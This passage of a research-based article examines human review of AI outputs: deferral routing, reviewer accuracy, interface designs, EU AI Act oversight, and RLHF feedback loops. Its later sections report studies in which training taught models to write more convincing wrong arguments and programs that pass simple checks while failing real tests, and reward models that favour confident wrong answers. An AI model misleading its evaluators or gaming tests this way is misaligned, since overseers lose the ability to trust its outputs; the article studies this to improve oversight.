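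The 2025 gain is also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it. But that can't explain most of the difference between the studies, because the 2026 study would have gained only 0.6 points with a threshold chosen the same way.

The kind of task probably matters more. On FACTS Search, the 2026 dataset most like the fact-checking task, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost exactly the gain that Jain and colleagues found. The FACTS Search gain is only three more correct answers, which is weak evidence, but there is a plausible explanation. A person can often look up a fact that an AI is unsure of, while a web search helps much less with a logic puzzle or an advanced chemistry question. The AI's confidence was also a good guide to its accuracy in fact-checking, but it was useless on the deception transcripts.

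### Treating the person as error-free

Some evaluations don't account for the reviewer's mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson tested their system on 500 of the hardest questions in a well-known collection of mathematics problems, and assumed that a human expert would answer every deferred question instantly and perfectly. Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 2.8% of the questions wrong. When it deferred the 7.5% on which its reasoning was longest, the error rate fell to about 1%.

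That 1% error rate covers only the questions the model kept. Those errors amount to about 0.9% of all questions, and the expert's errors on the other 7.5% add to that. If the expert gets a quarter of the deferred questions wrong, the total returns to 2.8%, and the organisation has paid for an expert without reducing errors. A good mathematician would probably do better than that, but an ordinary reviewer almost certainly wouldn't. The method also depends on the model, since deferring long answers brought no improvement for OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that they treat the expert as infallible, and suggest that later work should model the expert's errors.

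An evaluation makes a similar assumption if it counts a case as solved whenever the right answer is on the reviewer's list of candidates. People often choose wrongly from such lists, as the passport officers did. In the nine-dataset study, people saw only two suggestions, but on 20 of the 191 low-confidence questions the majority answered wrongly even though one suggestion was right. For the Big-Bench and GPQA questions among these, the right answer was often the second suggestion, and people may have settled on the first.

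### Telling people that the AI deferred

Developers often estimate a reviewer's accuracy from answers given before there was any router. Bondi and colleagues tested whether people behave the same way once they know an AI has passed a case to them. They showed 198 people 80 wildlife pictures each, all of which the AI had deferred. Some pictures came with a message that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's prediction, some with both and some with neither. The researchers chose the pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half.

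The table shows how often people were right. The two figures for visible predictions are approximate because they come from the paper's averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% | 56% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | 59% |

The message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. The researchers think people took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people spent on each picture.

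Showing the prediction without the message lowered accuracy by 8.7 points where the AI was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 where the AI was right. People already tended to agree with the AI's right answers, so there was less room for the prediction to raise accuracy than to lower it. In ordinary use, the AI would be right on 58% of deferred pictures instead of half. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by less than one point overall.

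The experiment also suggests that people's old answers can overstate how accurate people will be on the cases an AI defers. Individual volunteers in the original wildlife project had been right about 96% of the time on a balanced set of pictures. When the AI's prediction was hidden, the people in this experiment were right on 66% of the deferred pictures that the AI had classified correctly and 51% of those it had misclassified. For the mix of pictures that the system would really defer, their accuracy would be about 60%, only two percentage points better than the AI's. Some of the drop may reflect inexperience, since these people had seen only a short introduction and ten practice pictures.

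Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every setting. Two specialists familiar with the wildlife pictures also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but the AI's predictions affected them somewhat differently.

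## Designing the review step

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the organisation has to decide what appears on the screen, in what order, and how much work each of the reviewer's possible responses takes. Almost any of these choices can change how often reviewers accept the AI's output, but a good choice also makes them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If a choice only makes reviewers more likely to accept, or more likely to reject, it reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

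Suppose reviewers accept 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. If a new screen lowers acceptance of wrong outputs to 25% without changing acceptance of right ones, d′ rises to about 2.0, and the reviewers are better at telling the two apart. If acceptance of right outputs also falls to 80%, d′ stays at about 1.5, and the reviewers have only become more suspicious. In that case, with an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would reject about 8 more wrong outputs and 95 more right ones per 1,000 outputs reviewed.

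### The effort of making a correction

A common design lets reviewers accept an output with one click but makes them type the right answer if they reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether a figure accompanying each table, supposedly from an AI, was correct for a particular year and category of emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong. Half of the workers had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others could reject it without giving a correction.

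Workers who had to supply a value rejected fewer figures. In Beck and colleagues' terms, they undercorrected more (accepted more wrong figures) and overcorrected less (rejected fewer right ones). Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for workers who did not have to supply a value, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. The extra typing seems to have made workers more willing to accept figures, but not to have changed their judgement much.

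Beck and colleagues present this mainly as a warning, because reviewers let errors through to save effort. But most of the scored figures were wrong, which is unusual for a deployed system. With a highly accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would probably raise accuracy, though the design would still be bad for work in which a missed error does great harm. They suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct them. This should remove the incentive to accept outputs, but they haven't tested it, and the first group might reject more correct ones.

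The kind of error mattered far more than the typing. Workers caught 82% of errors where a figure had a wrong digit and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors of definition, where they had to apply rules such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. On another table the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. Making rejection easier won't help reviewers who don't understand the distinction they are checking, so those cases need a specialist or better training.

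### Bonuses, early errors and sceptical reviewers

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely, or the workers may already have been trying as hard as they could. By contrast, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that people followed wrong AI advice less often when a larger bonus was at stake. Bonuses can increase effort, but that doesn't help much when the reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge. Rewards may also affect abstention, though in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), having money at stake did not bring "I don't know" answers back to the level seen without AI advice.

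The first three figures were all wrong for half of the workers and all correct for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Starting reviewers on a few bad outputs therefore probably won't make them much more vigilant, though workers might react more strongly if someone pointed the errors out.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. Among the roughly 1,230 workers who had completed a survey on the subject at least a week earlier, those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. This doesn't establish that sceptics are better at recognising errors. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would score 57% and accepting everything 43%. Suspicion alone therefore raised accuracy, which it wouldn't do with a highly accurate AI.

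### Answering before seeing the AI

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt quick acceptance and make people think before they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs in an experiment with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained the replacements it suggested.

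In one forcing design, people answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two, based on the AI being wrong on a quarter of the questions.

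| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (approximate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. It recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion, and it seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. Since the AI was usually right, the two effects nearly cancelled out. People still became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Their d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, though both values are low and were estimated from rounded averages.

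The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting or asking. Waiting 30 seconds per case adds more than eight hours to a batch of 1,000. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the design more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead an organisation to choose the wrong design.

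Answering first looks less useful in a study of experts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the software's conclusions from the start, and the other eight recorded their own conclusions first. The table gives their accuracy on the findings that radiologists dispute least, for which the right answers are most reliable.

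| | Saw the AI from the start | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

These figures give a d′ of about 2.1 for the radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start and 2.0 for those who answered first. Answering first seems to have made radiologists less willing to agree with the AI without making them better at telling when it was right. The groups are small, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the AI was right on 94% of all findings and the radiologists on about 90%, so a general reluctance to follow it was unlikely to help.

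The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the software. They also asked for a colleague's opinion less often when they disagreed with the software, and found the software less useful. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so time wasn't the main drawback. If people rarely revise an answer they have committed to, the organisation is paying for AI advice that it barely uses.

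More recent tests of forcing give little support for applying it everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations on 373 people's judgements of violence risk in psychiatry. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 participants to review a piece of writing by GPT-4o, which had also set out a plan of the steps it would follow. Before the review, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest had no questions.

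Participants asked to look for assumptions missed fewer errors than those asked to consider changes to the plan, but neither group did significantly better or worse than people who were asked no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, even though the group that answered them gave the most accurate feedback in the simple comparison and the least accurate after adjustment for the tasks and the participants' characteristics. These results suggest that making people answer questions doesn't reliably help them find errors.

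### Separate judgements and a tiebreaker

Another way to protect reviewers' judgement is to never show them the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and the majority answer is used.

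If everyone's errors are independent and both people have the same accuracy, h, while the AI has accuracy a, then for a yes-or-no question:

accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If the people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right about 86% of the time, better than either alone. The first person and the AI disagree on 35% of cases, so the procedure takes an average of 1.35 human judgements per case.

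Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary AI advice, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, recognising fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, the researchers paired people who had judged it without AI, worked out the decision the procedure would have produced, and compared it with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an overall estimate of 4.45 points.

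The results depend on what happened when a person and the AI disagreed. The table shows how often the AI's answer became the final one.

| How the disagreement was settled | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person saw the AI's advice and could revise | 34% | 20% |
| A second person broke the tie | 71% | 53% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tiebreakers, who had no first answer to defend, sided with the AI much more often. They were barely better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (d′ works out to about 0.5 for tiebreakers and 0.4 for people with advice). Most of the gain came from giving the AI more weight, which helped because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements.

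By the same figures, tiebreakers would settle about 21 of those 34 disagreements correctly, but so would always siding with the AI. On average, the procedure did about as well as the AI alone, though the difference varied between datasets. The procedure is most attractive when people and the AI are similarly accurate but make different mistakes, or when the law requires a person to take part. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three tests with hotel reviews, because people could identify fake reviews only 51% of the time and so were little use as tiebreakers.

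The procedure requires a second human judgement in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Organisations can limit the staffing cost by having junior staff make the first judgement and an experienced colleague break ties. In five of the datasets, people in the least accurate third did about 17 percentage points better when the researchers paired them with someone from the most accurate third than when they received AI advice. A fairer test of whether the extra work is justified would compare the procedure with AI advice plus a second opinion, so that both options used the same amount of human work.

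The comparison also recombines past decisions instead of observing people at work. A real tiebreaker might treat a case differently if they realised it was in dispute. All of the tasks had two possible answers, so one side of any disagreement was right. If a question had more than two, the second person might propose a third answer, and the organisation would still have to choose one or abstain.

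### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can help reviewers tell correct outputs from incorrect ones if they show where to look. In the emissions task, for example, the software could highlight the cell from which it took a figure, along with the year and category headings. A worker could then quickly see if the software had used the wrong column. A paragraph about why the figure seemed plausible would take longer to read and wouldn't make the mistake easier to see.

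*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* supports this with experiments on the effort involved. When the task was hard, people given explanations used them and followed wrong advice less than people who saw only the AI's answer. When the explanations were hard to understand, people used them less and relied on wrong advice more. As *AI Watchdog* summarises the condition, checking the answer has to take less effort than solving the problem alone.

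In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, quoted evidence helped people check, but adding the AI's reasoning and verdict persuaded them even when the AI was wrong. In the nine-dataset study, the AI's two most likely answers often had the same effect. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern, in the datasets they analysed, of explanations helping people tell right advice from wrong.

Some errors are hard to check even with good evidence. A highlighted cell would probably help a reviewer catch a figure from the wrong year, but it would help less if the reviewer doesn't know whether the emissions in that cell cover the whole company.

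### Accurate and exaggerated confidence

A confidence score can guide a reviewer's attention if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of this with 110 people in five groups. Four groups received advice from AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. After seeing the advice, people were right 67% of the time with the least informative scores and 78% with the most informative. A fifth group also reached 78%, although its AI was right only 55% of the time. With 21 to 23 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the experiment suggests that an organisation choosing between two AI systems should compare the quality of their confidence scores as well as their accuracy.

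*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), another experiment, conducted at Stanford University, found that people can do better when the AI exaggerates its confidence. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answers. The tasks were dating paintings, identifying cities from photographs, detecting sarcasm, and guessing income levels from census data. The "AI" advice was actually the average response of earlier participants. It was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, while individuals working alone were right on 64% to 73%.

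The researchers first modelled how people respond to advice, including whether they would change their answer at all. They then searched for the exaggeration of the advice's confidence that would help most. Their formula multiplies the advice's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being right) by one number and adds another, without changing which answer the advice favours. If both numbers are 1, a true confidence of 50% appears as 73%, and 70% appears as 86%.

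About 50 people did each task, half of them with the exaggerated figures. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports accuracy gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points. A repeat of two of the tasks with British participants found gains of 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

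The exaggeration adds no information about which advice is right, because it preserves the order of the confidence scores. It works by making people more willing to accept advice from a source with better judgment than theirs. If the reviewer were the better judge, exaggerating the scores would probably do harm. The experiments didn't include specialists. The researchers also treated people's behaviour as fixed, so the benefit might fade once users learned from experience that a displayed confidence of 86% meant 70%.

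The main objection is that the display misinforms the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead people, and say that the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. James Zou, one of the three researchers, replies in the Stanford HAI article that even perfectly calibrated advice can't prevent every error, because a fallible person makes the final decision. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. A reviewer told to pass only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right would pass the one marked 86%, although its real chance was 70%, so the organisation would have defeated its own safeguard. If it wants the AI to have more influence, it can use separate judgements and a tiebreaker without giving anyone a false number.

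### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

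A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

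In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 40 such policies and concluded from the evidence that people can't do what the policies expect of them. He adds that the policies help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) also quotes him as saying that overseers have many cases and little time.

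The objection may be too general, since the child-welfare screeners and the best bail judges did catch some of the software's mistakes. But most of the judges did worse than the algorithm, so a rule can't assume that every qualified reviewer will succeed.

Another common defence of human oversight, given by Berger and colleagues, is that a human expert can be held legally and ethically accountable and an algorithm can't. This is a good reason to make someone responsible for a decision, but it doesn't show that the person will catch errors. It may also lead to the outcome Green fears, in which a reviewer takes the blame for mistakes they had little chance of noticing from what was on the screen.

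A defender of Article 14 could also point out that it requires effective oversight and places much of the burden on the system's design. On that reading, a system whose reviewers approve nearly every wrong output would fail the requirement, even with an override button and a warning about automation bias. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers showed that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. A specific demand, like the exam proctors' instruction to find independent evidence, seems more promising.

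Green (2021) would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. An agency could gather that evidence by mixing outputs it knows to be right or wrong into reviewers' ordinary work and recording how many of each they accept. The test would need enough right outputs to show whether reviewers reject them needlessly, and the wrong outputs would need to resemble the system's real errors.

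### Design choices compared

| Design choice | Error it reduces | Error it may add | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a corrected value with each rejection | Rejecting right outputs | Accepting wrong outputs | Moderate: one large experiment with small effects |
| Give judging and correcting to different people | Accepting wrong outputs to save effort | Rejecting right outputs | Untested |
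| Pay bonuses for accuracy | Accepting wrong outputs | None clearly shown | Mixed: helped in one set of experiments, no clear effect in another |
| Penalise wrong answers more than blanks | Answering unanswerable cases | False abstentions | Strong in theory, limited for AI review |
| Make reviewers answer first, wait or ask for the AI's output | Accepting wrong outputs | Rejecting right outputs | Moderate for over-reliance, weak for overall accuracy |
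| Ask questions about the AI's plan | Possibly accepting wrong outputs | Unclear | Weak: no significant difference from having no questions |
| Use separate judgements and a tiebreaker | Rejecting right AI answers | Accepting wrong AI answers that people also find plausible | Moderate: consistent across ten datasets, but not a live trial |
| Show evidence that makes checking cheaper | Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones | Few, if the evidence is relevant and complete | Moderate, and dependent on the task |
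| Show the AI's reasoning and verdict | Rejecting right outputs | Accepting wrong outputs | Fairly strong: several experiments |
| Show the AI's two most likely answers | Rejecting right outputs | Choosing a wrong suggestion | Weak to moderate: little gain over the AI alone |
| Show confidence that separates right from wrong | Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones | Either error, if the scores are unreliable on new cases | Limited: one small experiment |
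| Exaggerate the AI's confidence | Rejecting right outputs | Accepting wrong outputs, with a false idea of the risk | Limited: repeated in two countries, but only with an AI better than its users |
| Set the AI to flag more cases | Missing real problems | Upholding false alarms | Moderate, with opposite results for video and medical notes |

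## What happens when reviewers' judgments train the model

Organisations often use their reviewers' decisions to train the next version of the system. If a reviewer wrongly approves an answer, this training teaches the system to produce more answers like it.

### From ratings to rewards

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs or pick the better of two. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an output. They then adjust the original system so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model, which can score far more outputs than people could.

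When people choose between two outputs, A and B, the reward model usually learns scores that fit this formula:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The formula has no term for whether A is true.

Suppose reviewers approve 40% of confident wrong answers to unanswerable questions but only 20% of abstentions. The invented question-answering system abstained on 42 of its 50 unanswerable questions and answered 8, so reviewers would approve about 12 of the 50 outputs (23%). If training taught the system to answer all 50, reviewers would approve 20 (40%), but the share of these questions handled correctly would fall from 84% to zero.

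The same ratings also encourage guessing on questions that have an answer. If reviewers approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being right is approved with probability 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p). This is never below 40%, so even a guess with no chance of being right is approved more often than an abstention. For the system to learn to abstain when it is less than 50% sure, reviewers would have to approve 65% of abstentions.

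Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. Reviewers who press the wrong button one time in ten narrow the gap in ratings between good and bad outputs but don't change which rank higher. If reviewers consistently prefer the wrong kind of output, the reward model learns that preference more accurately as more ratings come in.

Corrected outputs can also serve directly as training examples, without a reward model. Any error that a reviewer lets through then enters the next model's training data. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic in labels pre-filled by software than in labels people made from scratch. They add that agreement between annotators can overstate the quality of pre-filled labels, since all the annotators may have followed the same suggestion.

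### What raters and reward models prefer

The approval rates above are invented, but real raters do mark down blank and cautious answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, while a separate group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating more than any other error, and much more than getting a fact wrong. Refusing a reasonable request is a fault, unlike abstaining on an unanswerable question, but a rater who doesn't check whether an answer exists can't tell the two apart.

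The researchers then told the AI models to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked some of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68, but this doesn't establish that an assertive tone raised the quality ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

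Raters may dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the human choices used to train one public reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. But an answer may not need such expressions for people to rely on it. In a separate test, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed to be certain.

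The reward model's preference was much stronger than the one in its training data. It gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements about capital cities, 0.82 to statements that expressed certainty and −1.86 to hedged ones. If those scores follow the usual formula, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged statements implies that people would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The comparison with the training data is rough, because the texts there differed in many ways besides the hedge, but it suggests that a reward model can turn people's mild bias against hedging into a severe penalty.

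Numerical confidence statements have a similar effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached randomly chosen high or low confidence scores to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for answers that people had rejected. Systems also reported high confidence in their own answers more often after RLHF than before it.

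This bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the older model that Zhou and colleagues had examined and four recent ones, including the leader of a public ranking. A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong answer. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" before the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. These models are public and fairly small, so the figure may not apply to the private ones large AI companies use.

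### An experiment that ran the whole loop

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes people worse at judging a system's outputs, which a biased reward model doesn't prove. They had people judge outputs the same systems produced before and after training.

In one task, an AI system read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could also see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, an AI system wrote programs to solve coding puzzles, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The students could run their own tests on the programs.

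For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the puzzle's two simplest official tests. Those tests resembled the simple checks people wrote in a pilot study.

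| Training reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The systems' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time.

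Wrong outputs were harder to recognise after training. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the invented evidence was more believable and the arguments were more consistent, without the contradictions that had helped people catch GPT-3.5's mistakes in earlier experiments. The programs became harder to read but better at passing simple checks. One passed all four of the tests its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the official ones.

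Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained system (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The researchers had also removed candidates who simply agreed with the AI during practice, which should have made the rest harder to mislead.

The time limit probably mattered. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too much for most people to read in three minutes, so the readers had to rely on the AI's argument. The researchers designed the programming reward to have the same weakness as the students' checks. A system trained on judgments from specialists with enough time might mislead people less. The experiment shows how training can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how much it discourages abstention, because the systems had no option to abstain.

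The best evidence that the reward caused the problem comes from a further test in which Wen and colleagues rewarded the systems only for outputs that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards.

Later research has examined parts of the loop separately. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models still favour direct wrong answers, so one condition for the effect remains. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) deliberately builds in the fault, using a reward that gives up to half a point for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Such an experiment can measure what a known bias does to a system, but can't show how often ordinary ratings produce one. Deliberate faults can also be easier to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a method that identifies deliberately sabotaged programs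 almost perfectly, and it did little better than chance on the faulty programs that ordinary training had produced.

Human feedback can also make systems more truthful. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, cites studies in which RLHF made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can presumably recognise many of those as false without research, but they can't do that with an invented statistic about an unfamiliar passage.

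### Tests that reward guessing

A system can learn to guess even if nobody mistakes a wrong answer for a right one. Most tests of AI systems penalise a wrong answer no more than a blank answer, so a guess can only help the score.

OpenAI's paper uses the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, as an example. A leading open model, told to give the date only if it knew it, named three different wrong dates in three attempts. Replying "I don't know" would have scored no better on a standard test, and over many such questions a model that guesses would occasionally be right and so score higher.

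This explanation doesn't depend on human raters. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists the two explanations separately, and they have different remedies. A program that compares answers with a key isn't affected by an assertive tone, but it still rewards guessing if blanks get no credit. Better-informed raters wouldn't fix that, and giving credit for blanks wouldn't stop a system from learning to write convincing wrong answers if raters kept approving them. When another AI model does the grading, both problems can occur together, because it may give no credit for a blank and also mark a bluff as correct.

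OpenAI's researchers examined ten widely used tests. Nine marked every answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggested that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with some invented content.

Test scores affect a system only if developers train on similar rewards or choose between versions by their scores. Both are plausible, since companies compete on these tests, but the paper argues from incentives and doesn't compare systems developed under different scoring rules. It also traces the errors to an earlier stage, when a system first learns from large amounts of text and can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that it has hardly ever seen. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the paper predicts that the system will invent at least 20% of birthdays. Grading helps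 to explain why later training doesn't remove these errors.

A search engine changes this only partly, because when a search doesn't find the birthday, the same scoring rule still favours a guess.

### Credit for abstaining

The researchers at OpenAI propose changing the main tests instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would state how confident the system must be before answering and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The same system could then do well under every penalty by answering whenever its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make the system.

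*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies the same idea to training. Its suggested penalties for a wrong answer range from 1 for homework help to 100 for medical diagnosis, equivalent to confidence thresholds of 50% and about 99%. With a penalty of zero, the method becomes ordinary right-or-wrong training, in which the system always answers. The method requires questions with known answers.

With written instructions, graders can give similar credit where no answer key exists, but they still have to recognise wrong answers. A grading prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 3 out of 5 for "I don't know", 2 for a wrong answer that expresses doubt and 1 for a confident wrong answer. If a fully right answer earns 5, a confident guess scores better on average than "I don't know" only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

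Rewarding caution can produce a system that hedges everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training systems to describe images, guards against this by penalizing vague phrases. Each caption is allowed a number of vague phrases that depends on its length, and each extra one cuts the reward by about 10%. Five extra phrases reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value. For a question-answering system, the equivalent safeguard is to train on enough answerable questions that needless abstention lowers the score.

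### Correcting the reward

Developers can also repair a reward model without collecting new ratings. Leng and colleagues took existing pairs of answers, attached high and low confidence scores to each, and retrained the reward model to score the answer people had chosen higher when its confidence was high, and the one they had rejected higher when its confidence was low. On school mathematics problems, a system trained with this reward model had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) 6.4 points lower than one trained in the usual way, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

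Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each score during training:

new score = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

The first score ignores the stated confidence. If an answer scores 1 point below the recent average, a stated confidence of 90% lowers its score by another 0.8 points, while a stated confidence of 10% raises it by 0.8. For an answer 1 point above the average, the effects are reversed. Both methods lowered calibration error across the researchers' tests while keeping accuracy about the same or better.

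Neither method checks whether an answer is true. The first treats the answer people chose as correct, and the second relies on the reward model's score. If reviewers consistently approve a convincing wrong answer, both methods would teach the system to state it with high confidence. The methods correct a bias towards confident wording, but not the errors of judgment that Wen and colleagues measured.

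Fein and colleagues instead change how the reward model processes an answer. They measure the average difference in its internal activity between answers with a hedge and the same answers without one, then remove the matching part of its activity before it scores a new answer. This significantly reduced the bias against hedging in all five models. After the change, the models preferred direct wording on questions where they could already identify the right answer, and hedged wording where they couldn't.

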